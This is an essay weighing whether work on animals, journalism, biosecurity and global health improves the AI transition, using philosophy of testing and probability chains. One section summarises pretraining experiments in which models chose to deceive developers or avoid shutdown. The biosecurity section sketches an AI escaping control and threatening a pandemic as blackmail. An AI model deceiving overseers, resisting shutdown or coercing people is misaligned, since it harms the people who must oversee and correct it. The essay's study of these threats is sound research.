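People who work on AI often claim that this work is also the best way to help the poor, protect animals and prevent pandemics. That is a broader claim than Oliver made for the opera. Lewis couldn't think of good examples of suspicious convergence among people working on the far future. He suspected that this was because of his own bias, or because such unusual causes attracted a selected group. A later commenter gave an example from AI, the belief that building enormous language models increases what AI can do and is also the best thing for safety.

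People who work on AI do have a common cause to point to, since a safe AI that could do most scientific research might help with all of these problems. That wouldn't make the laboratory in the donor's example the best grant for each problem, because keeping AI under control, ending factory farming and stopping a dictator from misusing AI are different tasks.

One test case is animal welfare. In March 2026, the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* invited people to vote on whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* largely agrees that it will. It says AI safety researchers already are the long-term animal welfare community, and expects factory farming to end because producing meat doesn't require a brain. It estimates, on instinct, that a future with flourishing humans and almost no present-day animals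 would be at least 90% as good as one with both.

A commenter answered that AI safety people seldom discuss animals in public, and often dismiss the worry by saying that some humans care about animals, so an AI that follows human values will too. The commenter thought this argument was probably correct, but too shallow for such high stakes. It is an example, on the AI side, of the early stopping that Lewis complained of. The post does better by considering reasons to work specifically on animals and AI, such as the possibility that developers might train AI systems not to care about animals and damage the systems' other values in the process. It still finds the case fairly tenuous.

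The projects ought to change here too. *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* considers the possibility that humans avoid an AI catastrophe in 90% of futures, but that those futures are still bad for animals. Someone who cares about animals might then concentrate on that 90%, where keeping AI under human control is no longer the main problem, and their work would look very different from ordinary AI safety. Someone who works on AI and says that the same research agenda is best for both humans and animals should be able to explain why the two goals don't require different work.

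AI workers pass one of Lewis's tests better than most, because many of them changed their minds and their jobs. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. If better arguments cause people to move, this shift is some evidence for prioritising AI. Lewis had noticed a similar drift from global poverty towards the far future, but gave an explanation that didn't depend on better arguments. Far more people had heard of global poverty, so those open to both causes usually encountered it first, and almost nobody could move in the other direction.

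Many newcomers now encounter AI before other causes. *Imprinting my mistake in cause prioritization* is a student's account of having to choose a problem for a pre-college programme and picking AI safety because it was the first one on the 80,000 Hours website. The student compares this to a duckling following the first moving object it sees. By the time doubts arose, the student had plans to spend a summer on AI safety work and probably to lead a student group, and so had a reason not to find out that another cause was better.

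Organisations also select for people who believe in their work. Zhang compares them to cryptocurrency start-ups, whose staff are nearly all optimistic about bitcoin because the doubters went elsewhere. Most people who publish estimates of the value of AI safety work chose to do that work, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different jobs.

The student decided to spend more time comparing causes, because losing three months of AI work would make only a small difference if AI came soon, while spending a career in the wrong field could make a large difference if AI came late.

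## Whether these claims can be tested

The student's plan to spend longer comparing causes is worthwhile only if something the student might learn would change the answer. Critics of indirect arguments about AI doubt that anything could. A health charity may believe that healthier countries will negotiate more calmly over AI, and a donor to journalism may believe that better reporting will lead to better laws. It isn't obvious what evidence would persuade either of them that they were wrong.

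### What people mean by "untestable"

Critics who call these claims untestable could mean any of three things. The first is that no possible result would count against the claim. The second is that results will arrive too late to guide decisions. The third is that people can observe only the intermediate steps, such as better reporting, and never the reduction in risk that those steps are supposed to produce.

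The philosopher Karl Popper worried about theories that no result could count against. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. The case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. Popper realised that the theory could explain any behaviour. It could explain both a man drowning a child and a man dying while trying to save one by his need to prove that he dared to do it. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse, so astronomers could have refuted it by finding no such shift. Popper concluded that anyone can find confirmations for nearly any theory, and that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions, which people would expect to fail if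 they had never heard of the theory.

Supporters of pandemic surveillance could argue as Adler did. If governments handle an AI crisis well, supporters could say that surveillance taught them to cooperate, and if governments handle it badly, that they would have done even worse without it. An explanation that fits either outcome gives a donor no reason to believe the claim, though the claim may still be true. Popper himself thought that Freud and Adler had seen much of importance.

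Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought this standard too strict. In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), he pointed out that scientists seldom drop a good theory because a fact contradicts it. They keep its central ideas and adjust the assumptions around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Copernicus. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift over the year, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. Astronomers kept the theory in the meantime, and the earlier instruments turned out to have been too imprecise.

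Marxists expected revolution in the most industrial countries, and when it came in Russia instead, they explained why. Lakatos objected that they made up such explanations after the event and never used them to predict anything new. Philosophers call explanations like these ad hoc. Suppose a health advocate predicts that healthier countries will cooperate more on AI, and the first few don't. The advocate might reply that the effect appears only under stable governments. That reply is ad hoc unless the advocate then names the countries that should cooperate next.

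Lakatos also wanted critics to be lenient with young research programmes, which may need decades to produce results. A donor who expects transformative AI in ten years can't be so patient. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in seventy-two years. The comet returned as predicted, after both men had died. This was an excellent test of the theory, but it came too late to help anyone who had to make a decision in the meantime.

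The AI transition will happen only once, so donors would learn little about a project's effect by waiting to see how it turns out. Suppose a project cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would have to observe about 1.4 million transitions with the project and as many without it. The evidence therefore has to come from the steps between the project and the transition, and its strength depends on how many steps there are and how they are connected.

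### A chain with five links

Suppose a donor pays to train journalists to cover AI. The training leads to better reporting, the reporting informs legislators, the legislators pass a better law, the government enforces it, and the law lowers the risk of catastrophe. If each of those five links has an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that they all hold is

*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031,*

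or about 3%.

The five-step plan sounds more likely to succeed than it is, because listeners tend to ask whether each step could happen, and each could. Extra detail makes the plan easier to picture, but every added step is also one more thing that has to go right. Even if each step has an 80% chance, all five happen only 33% of the time. For an even chance overall, each step needs about an 87% chance.

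A critic can abuse the same arithmetic by splitting one step into several. "The training leads to better reporting" could become three steps: the journalists attend, they learn something, and their editors print the result. If each has a 50% chance, the total drops to 0.8%, even though the plan hasn't changed. To avoid both mistakes, the donor should ask how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones have happened*.

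The answer often differs from 50%, because the links share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that the country has a healthy political system, with a free press, attentive legislators and competent regulators. In a healthy system each link holds 80% of the time, and in an unhealthy one 20% of the time. Each link taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all five hold is

*(0.5 × 0.8⁵) + (0.5 × 0.2⁵) = 0.164,*

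more than five times the earlier figure. Better reporting would itself be a sign that the system is healthy, so once it appears, the chance that legislators learn from it rises to 68%. By the last link the chance is almost 80%. If the links always held or failed together, the whole chain would hold half the time. But success at one step can also make a later step less likely. Good reporting might alarm AI companies into lobbying against the law, and the total could then be below 3%.

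Parallel routes also raise the odds. The journalists might inform legislators, worry voters, prompt regulators to ask for new powers, or embarrass a company into dropping its opposition. If each route to the law has three independent links at 50%, it works 12.5% of the time, and at least one of the four works 41% of the time. The government still has to enforce the law and the law has to reduce the risk. At 50% each, those two links lower the figure to about 10%. Adding more routes can't raise it above 25%, because every route depends on both links.

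Only routes that the project itself opens count in its favour. Suppose that legislators' own staff and a think tank each have a 50% chance of explaining AI to them anyway. This makes a good law more likely, but the journalists make a difference only in the quarter of cases where both the staff and the think tank fail, so their contribution falls from 3% to 0.8%.

The plan could still be worth funding with a 3% chance of success. If the law would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure), a 3.1% chance of achieving that would save 250,000 lives in expectation, far more than the 20,000 that $100 million of bed nets would save. But the donor has no good way to tell whether the chance is 3% or 0.3%, or whether the law would make matters worse.

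### Tests that a donor could run now

The simplest test is for funders to write down what would count as failure before they spend the money. The donor to journalism might predict that, a year after the course, AI researchers who don't know which reporters took it will find at least a fifth fewer errors in those reporters' articles than in articles by applicants who didn't get a place. If they don't, the donor stops paying. A prediction that legislators will mention AI more often would be worthless, because they will do so anyway. Stating a threshold makes it harder to explain away a failure afterwards, but it can't show that the later links in the causal chain hold, and an organisation that is nervous about failing may set a threshold it can't miss. 80,000 Hours has set a weaker condition for dropping its focus on AI, because it would do so if its staff changed their minds but hasn't specified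 any event that would change them.

Donors can also test links separately. If the journalism course has more applicants than places, the organisers can choose by lottery and compare the winners' later work with the losers'. Researchers could send a briefing to a random half of the legislators' offices and quiz staff in every office a month later.

These experiments can do more to refute a chain than to confirm it. In the five-link example with independent links, a good result that raised the first link from 50% to 95% would raise the probability of the whole chain only from 3.1% to 5.9%, while a bad result that lowered the link to 5% would cut it to 0.3%. Among the links that are cheap to test, the donor should therefore start with the one that seems most doubtful. Even several good results wouldn't show that legislators learn from newspapers in an AI crisis, when they may have only days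 to act.

Published evaluations that trace a grant's effects all the way to the AI transition are hard to find. The closest examples, such as GiveWell's correction for nets that others would have bought and Šimčikas's discount for obsolete pledges, come from other fields and each cover only one step between a grant and its effect. Both are forecasts, so someone still has to check them against what happened.

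For later links, the donor can ask for conditional forecasts. Forecasters might put the chance of a good AI law by 2029 at 40% if the donor funds journalists in a given state, and at 25% if the donor doesn't. The donor then has an estimate long before the outcome is known. But the 15-point gap may not be the effect of the funding, because forecasters may expect the donor to pick states where legislators are already interested in AI, and a law is likelier in those states with or without the journalists. Also, no one can score the forecast for the choice the donor didn't make. If the donor chose by lottery among a dozen suitable states, the choice wouldn't depend on legislators' interest, and the results would show whether the forecasters were roughly right on average about funded and unfunded states.

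A proposed mechanism can be tested against past shocks. Caleb Watney observes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that big policy changes tend to come in bursts. The Soviet launch of Sputnik led the United States to create NASA and the military research agency DARPA within a year, and most of America's modern biosecurity rules date from the short period after the anthrax attacks. If AI law follows this pattern, having a draft bill ready when a crisis comes may matter more than gradually improving what legislators know.

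But people usually pick historical examples after they know how each one turned out. Watney also mentions that governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so someone looking for an example of a slow response could find one in the same essay. It would be fairer to list the shocks first, predict from the theory which governments should have coped best, and only then look up the results. COVID-19 is unusually useful for this test because experts had scored countries' preparedness before it began. Even so, a mechanism that worked in a pandemic might not work when the danger is an AI system that can plan around the response.

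The last test is to ask whether someone who started with the goal of improving the AI transition would have chosen the project. Lewis suggested something similar as a way to notice motivated reasoning. A funder could remove the names from fifty proposals, give them to people who know AI policy well and have no ties to the applicants, and ask which they would fund to improve the transition. If nobody picks the journalism course, its supporters would need to explain why they think it would help. The exercise can't show that the course would fail, because the judges may not know what good reporters can achieve and will have favourites of their own.

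### Cluelessness

Some philosophers have a deeper doubt, which better tests of single links wouldn't remove. They think people can't tell even whether the long-run effects of their actions are good or bad on balance. Philosophers usually call this cluelessness.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) begins with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and then other people, by a few seconds. Eventually the delays change when some couple conceives, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then a consequence of the good deed.

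Greaves argues that these consequences don't fade, because the number of people affected grows with each generation, and that random gains and losses don't cancel out. If *n* independent effects are each equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of *n*. Ten thousand effects, each as large as the benefit to the old lady, would typically add up to about eighty times that benefit, for better or worse. Nobody can know which of two actions will actually turn out better.

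Greaves doesn't find this troubling, because a person can still decide by the consequences they expect. There is no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to a kind child than to think that *not* helping her will. Someone who gives the two possibilities equal weight can ignore both and decide by the benefit to the old lady. The philosopher James Lenman objected that equal weights don't follow from ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might give "red" a chance of one half, if they divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or a much smaller chance, if they count red as one of many colours. Greaves accepts that ignorance doesn't always justify equal weights, but thinks the rule is safe enough for accidental effects like those of helping the old lady.

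Complex cluelessness, as Greaves calls it, is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect opposing indirect effects. Hinchcliffe's two opposing effects of better health are one example. Another is a strict AI law, which might restrain careless companies or drive them to countries with no such law. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so a donor can't assume they cancel out.

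The earlier calculation for civil-service reform gave it a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm. Someone who takes complex cluelessness seriously would deny that the evidence supports any number so exact. Suppose it supports only a range of 40% to 60% for the chance of helping. The reform is then worth anything from minus 32,000 to plus 32,000 expected lives. The nets directly save 20,000 lives, which is inside that range, so the donor can't say which is better.

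*The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (DiGiovanni, 2025) extends the doubt even to reducing existential risk and improving institutions, which most readers would think safe. Many of the futures that matter haven't occurred to anyone, so nobody can give them a probability. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) concludes that people who care about all consequences equally should suspend judgment about which strategy is better overall.

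This conclusion gives no special support to bed nets, because nets have remote consequences too. If nobody can weigh those, nobody can say that nets do more good than harm in total, since suspending judgment about an effect is different from scoring it at zero. A donor can still prefer nets by setting aside effects too obscure to judge, but that is a further choice about how to decide, and it doesn't follow from cluelessness.

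The argument is still in dispute. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for replies, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique. One of the selected entries, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, grants that unknown possibilities may overturn people's conclusions, but argues that judging each action by its effect on the welfare of the whole world makes a hard task harder. It proposes that people begin with the reasons for and against particular actions.

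Another reply is that the argument would also undermine everyday decisions. In a forum discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a commenter observed that similar reasoning seems to apply to decisions about one's own interests, but said they still wouldn't walk blindly into the road outside their hotel. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity alone makes judgment impossible. It is a weaker defence of forecasts about AI, because we know the danger of walking into traffic from experience and have no such experience of an AI transition.

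Vaintrob and West apply a more practical rule to animal work. They ignore effects after the shift unless they have a "concrete, articulable reason" to expect them, so they can still compare projects by the good they do before it. DiGiovanni's view doesn't allow this comparison.

The same rule would be useful for the AI transition. "Legislators read newspapers" would not satisfy it, but "This committee will draft the AI liability bill next spring, and its staff rely on three reporters who have applied for the course" probably would, and a donor could check each part. One weakness of the rule is that articulate people can produce concrete reasons for almost anything, as the five-link story shows. Another is that where complex cluelessness applies, there are concrete reasons on both sides.

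### Whether AI systems should read alignment research

Direct AI safety work faces the same difficulties. One example involves pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language model, when the model learns from a vast body of text. That text includes alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, unless developers remove it.

According to Watney, head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, the consensus in AI safety two or three years ago was to include safety research in training data so that models would deeply understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the same research can teach models how to evade the safeguards it describes. Informed specialists therefore changed their minds within about three years about whether a simple measure would help or harm.

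Not everyone shared the earlier consensus. Beren (2023), in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, argued that an AI system could hardly deceive its overseers unless it knew that it was an AI system, how they tested it and what behaviour they hoped to see. Removing the main alignment forums and machine-learning papers would probably eliminate about 80% of the text that teaches this. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* instead proposed collecting even more material, including researchers' conversations, screen recordings and document histories, to train models that could help with the research. Beren's answer was to leave alignment research out at first and teach it to the model only after checking that the model was safe.

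Both sides could give concrete reasons, and a donor applying Vaintrob and West's rule in 2023 could have funded either. The arguments couldn't settle whether the effect was positive or negative, but researchers could test part of it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only what the model read about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The version that read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a version whose text contained very little about AI. A third version read the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well under pressure. It chose the misaligned action 9% of the time.

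The researchers had based the invented documents on those same scenarios, so the last result might have reflected little more than familiarity with them. To check, they held back about 1,500 textbook questions and wrote no documents for them. The figures on these questions were 40%, 22% and 6%, so the improvement had carried over to questions that the documents didn't cover.

This supports removal less than it first appears to, because the experiment removed nearly all discussion of AI, including science fiction, and tested whether models imitate the AI systems they read about. Watney and Beren were instead worried that models will learn how to evade safeguards, and testing a small model on two-choice questions can't show much about that. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said they didn't expect to recommend filtering. Models that knew little about AI would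 be worse at helping with alignment research and advising policymakers, and adding good examples worked better anyway.

One result reversed between versions of the study. In the earlier version, after both models had gone through later safety training, a model trained on extra documents about *misaligned* AI still chose badly 60% of the time, against 46% for the ordinary model. In the newer version, such a model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues had used far more invented text and introduced it earlier in training.

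In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI then tested whether the benefit would survive in a more capable model. Its researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems. On questions like the original ones, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. When the copies carried out tasks as agents, the researchers found no significant difference on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AI.

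OpenAI's researchers suggest that they may have used too few documents or introduced them too late. This is the kind of rescue Lakatos described, and it is respectable because someone can test it by adding more documents earlier and seeing whether the benefit lasts.

AI safety researchers have an advantage over people in most other fields because they can train several copies of a model that differ in only one respect. Nobody can do the same with a country to test a change to its civil service. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip for each version, and other researchers tested the next link in the chain within months. The advantage is smaller for later links. Neither experiment measured whether developers would adopt the method, whether it would work on systems much more capable than today's, or whether it would lower the risk of catastrophe. A donor who funds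 this research has to estimate those links much as a donor who funds journalists does.

Watney takes the reversal as a reason to build institutions that can change course, because it is hard to know today which technical rules to enforce. That proposal needs a test too. If an institution is meant to be useful in every possible future, hardly any event could show that it was useless, which Popper would have counted as a fault. One of Watney's examples is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that assesses AI progress. Watney sees essentially no downside to funding it properly, at about $84 million a year. Supporters could make the claim easier to test by naming something the centre should achieve by a certain date, such as finding a dangerous ability in a new model before outside testers do, and agreeing beforehand that missing the target would count as a failure.

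## Biosecurity as protection against AI-related threats

Biosecurity has a more direct link to AI than most fields said to improve the AI transition. Its work is to prevent, detect and limit dangerous outbreaks, whether they begin naturally, by accident or through an attack. If AI makes attacks easier, anything that protects people from outbreaks also protects them from one of AI's dangers.

### Three routes from pandemics to AI outcomes

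One route is misuse, in which AI helps people cause a pandemic. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that he thinks AI gives the most help to people with mid-level skills. The most capable states could already do terrible things without it, and most novices would fail even with it. In most public trials, AI helped novices little. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was helping people with PhD-level training a good deal by late 2025, though the samples were small.

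An AI system could also use disease for blackmail. If it escaped human control, people would rush to find and shut down every copy of it, but a credible threat to release a disease might make them hesitate, much as nuclear weapons make countries hesitate to attack Russia. Moulange adds that a hostile AI might also use disease to kill people outright, or to weaken societies while it did something else. An AI can't fall ill, so it wouldn't have the reason states have often had to fear being harmed by their own biological weapons.

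The last route is distraction, which doesn't require an attacker. A natural pandemic during the transition would leave officials less time for decisions about AI, and might push them to accept emergency powers or hasty uses of AI that they would otherwise refuse. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on crises in a world with advanced AI, including a biological one. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the biological exercise and proposes better early warning, more intelligence work and playbooks written in advance. The evidence for this route is weak, because an exercise that exposes gaps in a plan still can't show how much worse decisions about AI would be in a real pandemic.

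### What the estimates measure

Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at "something like 1% to 2%". This is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. He asked listeners not to rely on his word alone, and said that a survey of experts had produced a similar number.

In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put this risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists at working out why experiments had failed. AI has met that condition. Wiblin (2026), who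 interviewed Moulange, reports that the best systems scored about 45% on such a test and the best human teams about 40%. But the 1.5% includes epidemics that people would cause without AI, so AI accounts for only 1.2 percentage points of it.

Another estimate covers only attackers who act alone. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that the annual chance of such an attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss it values at about $100 billion.

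At $5,000 a life, bed nets could save 12,000 people for $60 million. A biosecurity programme that removed all of this extra risk would therefore have to cost less than $60 million a year to beat the nets on these deaths alone. The figures imply an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths. People who rank biosecurity far above bed nets must also be counting on either the chance of a much worse pandemic or the damage a pandemic would do to the AI transition.

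According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, RAND's August 2026 report calls the danger from AI-enabled bioweapons potentially catastrophic but manageable, and its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* identifies the most immediate problem as AI supplying knowledge that used to take years to acquire. Attackers still need laboratories, equipment and trained people, but the report describes these obstacles as weakening.

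### Defences that work against any outbreak

Clean indoor air, protective equipment, early detection and broad vaccines protect people whoever the attacker is, and even if an outbreak has no attacker. 80,000 Hours reports that Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving thinks its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half.

Part of the plan is to stockpile reusable respirators, which might cost $5 to $10 each and keep for about twenty years. A good one cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne pathogens to about a hundredth, or to about one ten-thousandth if both people in an encounter wear one. Unlike a law or a company's pledge, the respirators would work just as well after AI had transformed the economy, as long as someone could still distribute them.

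To detect outbreaks early, the non-profit SecureBio sequences genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance which diseases to look for. It wants usable results three days after a sample is taken, down from fourteen. If infections doubled every three days (an illustrative rate), a warning eleven days earlier would come when about a thirteenth as many people were infected. But the warning helps only if someone acts on it, and countries that look prepared may not. SecureBio also says that protecting a whole country would take far more money than it has.

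According to Wiblin, several vaccines that each protect against a whole family of viruses are in mid-stage or late-stage trials. Moulange would give them to soldiers and essential workers in advance, partly so that potential attackers would expect society to keep running. Cleaner indoor air would reduce ordinary colds and flu as well, though fitting enough buildings with the equipment could take many years.

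### Defences aimed at AI-assisted attacks

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it and whether the sequence is dangerous. American rules require these checks for federally funded research but not for all private orders, which the Belfer Center wants them to cover. Moulange's think tank found that compulsory screening would be worth its cost even if Britain were the only country to adopt it. AI makes screening more important, as it does the limits on weapon ingredients that Clatterbuck mentioned, but screening can also stop attackers who don't use AI.

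Developers can also train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, or limit who may use certain abilities. Anthropic, for example, withheld some biology research abilities from general users of its most capable model, as Axios reported in August. The Belfer Center objects that these safeguards are mostly voluntary, so competition could weaken them. They are also weaker when a developer publishes the model itself, because anyone can then retrain it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, but Wiblin says in his summary of the interview that undoing this costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, and may cost only thousands within two years.

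RAND recommends nine measures that back one another up. They limit access to dangerous information and materials, monitor for signs of misuse and discourage people from attempting it. Restrictions on biological data could slow medical research, so Guerra suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the riskiest datasets.

A donor who isn't sure how dangerous AI is will want to know which defences would still be useful if AI adds little risk. The survey's medians allow a rough comparison if we assume that there is also a 3% chance each year of a natural epidemic of similar size (an invented figure), and that each defence works equally well against everything it covers.

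| Defence | Annual risk it covers if AI adds danger | If AI adds none | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air, respirators, detection, broad vaccines | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |
| DNA screening | 1.5% | 0.3% | 20% |
| Model safeguards | 1.2% | 0% | None |

If engineered epidemics would be much worse than natural ones, general defences would keep a smaller share of their value, but they are still the safer choice for someone who doubts that AI matters much. Even so, screening may be the better use of a small budget, because campaigning for a screening rule can cost far less than protecting a population.

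### Resilience, and what the label changes

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. Prevention makes the shock less likely, but resilience can also do this by deterring attackers who expect an attack to achieve little. RAND treats public-health preparedness as a deterrent for this reason, and another Belfer Center report proposes "deterrence by resilience" as a national strategy.

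The non-profit OpenAI Foundation uses "resilience" more broadly. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, its head of AI resilience, applies the word to everything society needs to reduce AI's risks and enjoy its benefits. His model is how people made fire safer with building codes, hydrants and fire brigades. However, cities could learn from thousands of fires that left most of the world untouched, while people may get few chances to learn to handle engineered pandemics. Zaremba accepts that there is far less time to build resilience to AI than the millennia it took for fire or the decades it took for electricity.

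The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to spend at least $1 billion in a year, counts preparing for pandemics as protection from AI and treating cancer as a benefit that AI can bring. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor) puts biosecurity under AI resilience, together with work on model safety and on AI's effects on children, although the biosecurity programme also covers natural outbreaks. Curing diseases has its own heading. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants under that heading for scientific datasets, including data for personalised cancer vaccines.

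In the clearest case, the "AI resilience" label doesn't seem to have changed the choice of project. The Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million for early detection under that label, but Open Philanthropy had earlier given $570,000 to SecureBio's early-warning project under "Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness". Zaremba favours defences that work against any pathogen because AI could help people create many kinds of threat. Coefficient Giving asks for much the same defences under the heading of biosecurity, and a funder who worries about the worst pandemics could choose them without thinking about AI. Coefficient Giving's list also includes protecting the food supply, which Zaremba doesn't mention.

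The label may have had more effect on the amount of funding. The Foundation has promised large sums for AI resilience, and nobody outside it can tell whether it would have promised as much to a programme only about pandemics.

In Britain, the AI label affects what biosecurity money can buy. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the government will spend £100 million on a laboratory that uses AI to find biological threats and speed up vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in the form of computing credits, access to models and technical support, so up to two-thirds of the total can't pay for respirators or air filters.

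The biosecurity field is also taking up AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI its sixteenth technology priority.

### Whether the defences would be enough

AI may advance biology faster than people can build defences. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that faster science would lead to someone knowing how to make an extinction-level disease sooner, even if no AI system ever helped an attacker. If a century of progress happened in ten years, governments would have a tenth of the time to prepare. The essay argues against rushing to build superintelligence as a cure for biological risk, which is no reason to stop buying respirators, but its reasoning favours defences that people can put in place soon.

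Commenters replied that AI could also speed up the work of managing biological research, and that people could steer AI towards monitoring and defence. One compared biology with computer security, where even a short head start lets defenders fix the flaws that AI finds. Another agreed that defenders should win in computer security, but saw no guarantee of that in biology.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that biosecurity could stop a misaligned AI, because one far more intelligent than people could get round any defence or choose another weapon. Moulange answers that even a superintelligence would need a laboratory, equipment and people or machines to do the work. Wiblin adds that if AI improves gradually, each extra defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, which gives the AI less reason to attempt one.

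How much biosecurity helps against a hostile AI depends on what else the AI could do. Suppose the AI has three independent ways to force people to obey, each with a 50% chance of working (invented figures). Removing the biological one lowers the chance that at least one works from 87.5% to 75%. If disease were the AI's only weapon, removing it would lower the chance from 50% to zero. Someone who expects a hostile AI to have many weapons should value biosecurity mainly for its effects on misuse and distraction.

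Better defences might also encourage AI companies to take more risks, or give them an answer to critics who ask for caution. SecureBio has a related conflict of interest, because it tests OpenAI's models for biological dangers while receiving a grant from the Foundation. It says the grant can pay only for detection, and that a separate team with its own budget does the testing.

### Whether biosecurity counts as AI work

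Clatterbuck's reconstruction of the case for AI included the premise that only direct work on AI can make the transition go well. Biosecurity looks like a good counterexample. A supporter could save the premise by classifying biosecurity as AI work, but this would settle the argument by definition, and they could do the same for any other field that turned out to help.

The definition alone can also change which project a donor funds, if the donor ranks projects by transition value. In the invented scores for the donor's four proposals, pandemic surveillance had 60 points of direct value and 50 of transition value, and the AI laboratory had 80 of transition value. Suppose that 40 of surveillance's 60 direct points come from stopping AI-assisted attacks. These points count as direct value if surveillance is a health project, and as transition value if a good transition includes preventing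 such attacks, as it does in Koehler's description. The donor should count them only once, so surveillance scores 110 in total either way. But counting them as transition value raises surveillance's transition score to 90, above the laboratory's 80, and the donor would then move the $10 million from the laboratory to surveillance.

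## Global health and its long-run side effects

A donor can plausibly count pandemic surveillance as AI work, but would struggle to count bed nets. The direct benefit of nets is unusually well measured, while any effect on AI would come indirectly, through children growing up, economies expanding and governments changing. If work in other cause areas should be judged chiefly by its effect on the AI transition, donors should value nets mainly for that remote effect, which makes global health the hardest case for this view.

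### Flow-through effects

In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that the people a health programme helps become better able to help others, who help others in turn. He thought these indirect benefits might exceed the direct ones. He relied on broad evidence that life has improved in nearly every measurable way since the Industrial Revolution and that richer countries do better on health, education and civil rights. He also guessed that faster development was now safer than slower development, giving climate change and nuclear war as examples. Someone who fears that AI is arriving too quickly would dispute that guess.

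Karnofsky illustrated the idea with two problems. A donor has a 10% chance of solving the first, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving the second, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, working on the second is ten times better, because it saves 1,000 lives in expectation rather than 100. But if each person saved has a 1% chance of going on to tackle the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as the donor, then about ten of the 1,000 survivors would try. Together they would have roughly a 1% chance of solving the second problem.

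Karnofsky concluded that the first problem was now about ten times better, but this leaves out the 90% chance that the donor saves nobody. With that included, the first problem is worth about 1,100 lives and the second about 1,000, so the side effects still close a tenfold gap.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that side effects would usually be roughly proportional to direct effects, so counting them wouldn't change the ranking. He later acknowledged that the example might apply where success is all-or-nothing and changes the world, which is much how supporters of the chief-measure claim see the AI transition. But children saved by bed nets would have to grow up in time to affect the transition, and a two-year-old saved in 2027 will be 15 in 2040.

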